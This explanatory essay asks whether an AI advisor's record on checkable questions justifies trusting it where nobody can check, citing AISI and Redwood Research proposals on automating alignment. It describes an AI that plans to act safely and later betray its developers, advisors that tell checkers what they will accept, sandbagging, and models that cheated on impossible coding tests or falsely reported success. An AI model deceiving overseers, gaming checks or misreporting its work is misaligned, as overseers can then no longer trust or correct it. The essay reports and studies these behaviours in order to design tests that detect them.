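Most evidence about a superhuman advisor will come from questions that someone can check, such as mathematics with formal proofs or resolved forecasts. People disagree about whether success on those questions justifies relying on the advisor on questions that nobody can check. The dispute is most developed in AI safety, where researchers hope AI systems will do much of the work of making later systems safe.

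If checking an answer takes a lot of resources but is still feasible, evaluators can largely settle the question by auditing a random sample, provided the advisor can't predict which answers they will choose. The dispute is therefore about questions whose answers nobody could feasibly check.

Optimists expect models' skills and good conduct to carry over beyond the tasks that people can check. In one version of this view, training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve models on tasks that people can't check well. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, attribute this version to a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Carlsmith argues more cautiously, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, that people can start with research they can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, have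 AI systems do a great deal of it, and use the results to help with the more conceptual work.

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, are sceptical that AI skills carry over to tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system. Nobody can measure how well a skill has carried over to such a task without being able to evaluate performance on it. Good writing by AI is weak evidence that skills carry over, because people judge writing fairly reliably and can train models on it directly.

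They also expect the remaining errors to be unusually hard to find, because training on human feedback removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Ten AI-written papers that find a new system safe may also all rely on the same false assumption.

Suppose one advisor reports its best judgment on every question, and another reports whatever a checker is most likely to accept. If checkers are right on 95% of the checkable questions, both advisors could be right on 95% of them too. An evaluator who initially thought an advisor was equally likely to be either type would still think so after seeing a thousand of its answers to these questions. On questions where checkers are right only 67% of the time, the first advisor might still be right 95% of the time, but the second would be right 67% of the time.

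A good record on checkable questions is strong evidence of an advisor's ability but much weaker evidence that it will use that ability in the same way elsewhere. *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* proposes that if a model can do a task, and people can check whether it has, they can nearly always train it to do so, unless the model is wildly superhuman. If that is right, even an advisor with bad aims will usually perform well on checkable tasks after training.

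### What an advisor might do where nobody can check

The most worrying possibility is deliberate deception. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* describes a hypothetical AI that plans to do six-month tasks safely and then betray its developers when they put it in charge of creating its successor. The essay argues that developers might be able to detect such a plan while the AI is still doing the six-month tasks.

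An advisor may also aim to look successful. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Researchers caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they might not have such knowledge about an open question.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* raises two further possibilities that involve no bad intent. Developers who train and test an advisor against human judgment may get one that reproduces that judgment, mistakes included. Groups of AI systems working for months without outside correction might also reinforce one another's false beliefs.

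How far an expert should rely on the advisor depends on why it gives wrong answers. If it is simply less accurate on questions she can't check, she should follow it until its accuracy falls below her own. If it chooses when to mislead her, its average accuracy is a poor guide to how much she could lose. Suppose 99 questions are worth 1 point each and one is worth 200. An expert who is right 80% of the time would score about 239 points on average, and an honest advisor that is right 95% of the time would score about 284. An advisor that is equally accurate on the 1-point questions but lies on the 200-point question would be right on about 94% of all questions but score only about 94 points.

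### Evidence that would help settle the dispute

Redwood Research proposes testing how the quality of checking during training affects an advisor's behaviour. Developers could train three versions of an advisor with checkers who are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, then score all three with the best checkers available. If all three versions are right about 90% of the time, their accuracy doesn't depend much on their checkers, which supports the hopeful view. If they score 70%, 80% and 90%, they have probably learned to satisfy their checkers. Developers could vary the length and difficulty of the tasks in the same way.

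The last step, from questions only the best experts can check to questions nobody can check, would still be an extrapolation. Redwood Research expects such tests to provide useful evidence but not a high level of assurance. The tests would also mislead if the advisor recognised them and behaved differently. Redwood largely sets this problem aside in its proposal, to be treated separately.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after the advisor's training data ended. Redwood Research suggests using work that institutes have completed but never published. In both cases, the evaluator knows a result that the advisor doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of AI-written papers while another team looks for them with AI help. This would show what kinds of error reviewers miss.

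An evaluator could adapt the design of *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) to test whether people carry their reliance over sensibly to new questions. In that study, language models read a source's reports about which options paid off and a verified record for one old option, then answered a question about two new options. The record could help with the new question only by showing whether the source was honest. Without a record, every large model tended to call the source a liar when its reports reversed.

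In a version for people, participants would check an advisor's answers to some questions and then receive its advice on others that only the evaluator could check. Some advisors would be honest throughout, while others would mislead only on the second set. Participants couldn't tell the two kinds apart, because both would do equally well on the first set, but the evaluator would tell participants how common each kind was.

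Appropriate reliance then has a clear standard. Suppose honest advisors are right 95% of the time and misleading ones are always wrong on the second set. If 10% of advisors are misleading, the advice is right 85.5% of the time, so a participant who is right 80% of the time on her own should follow it. She should stop following it if more than about 16% of advisors are misleading.
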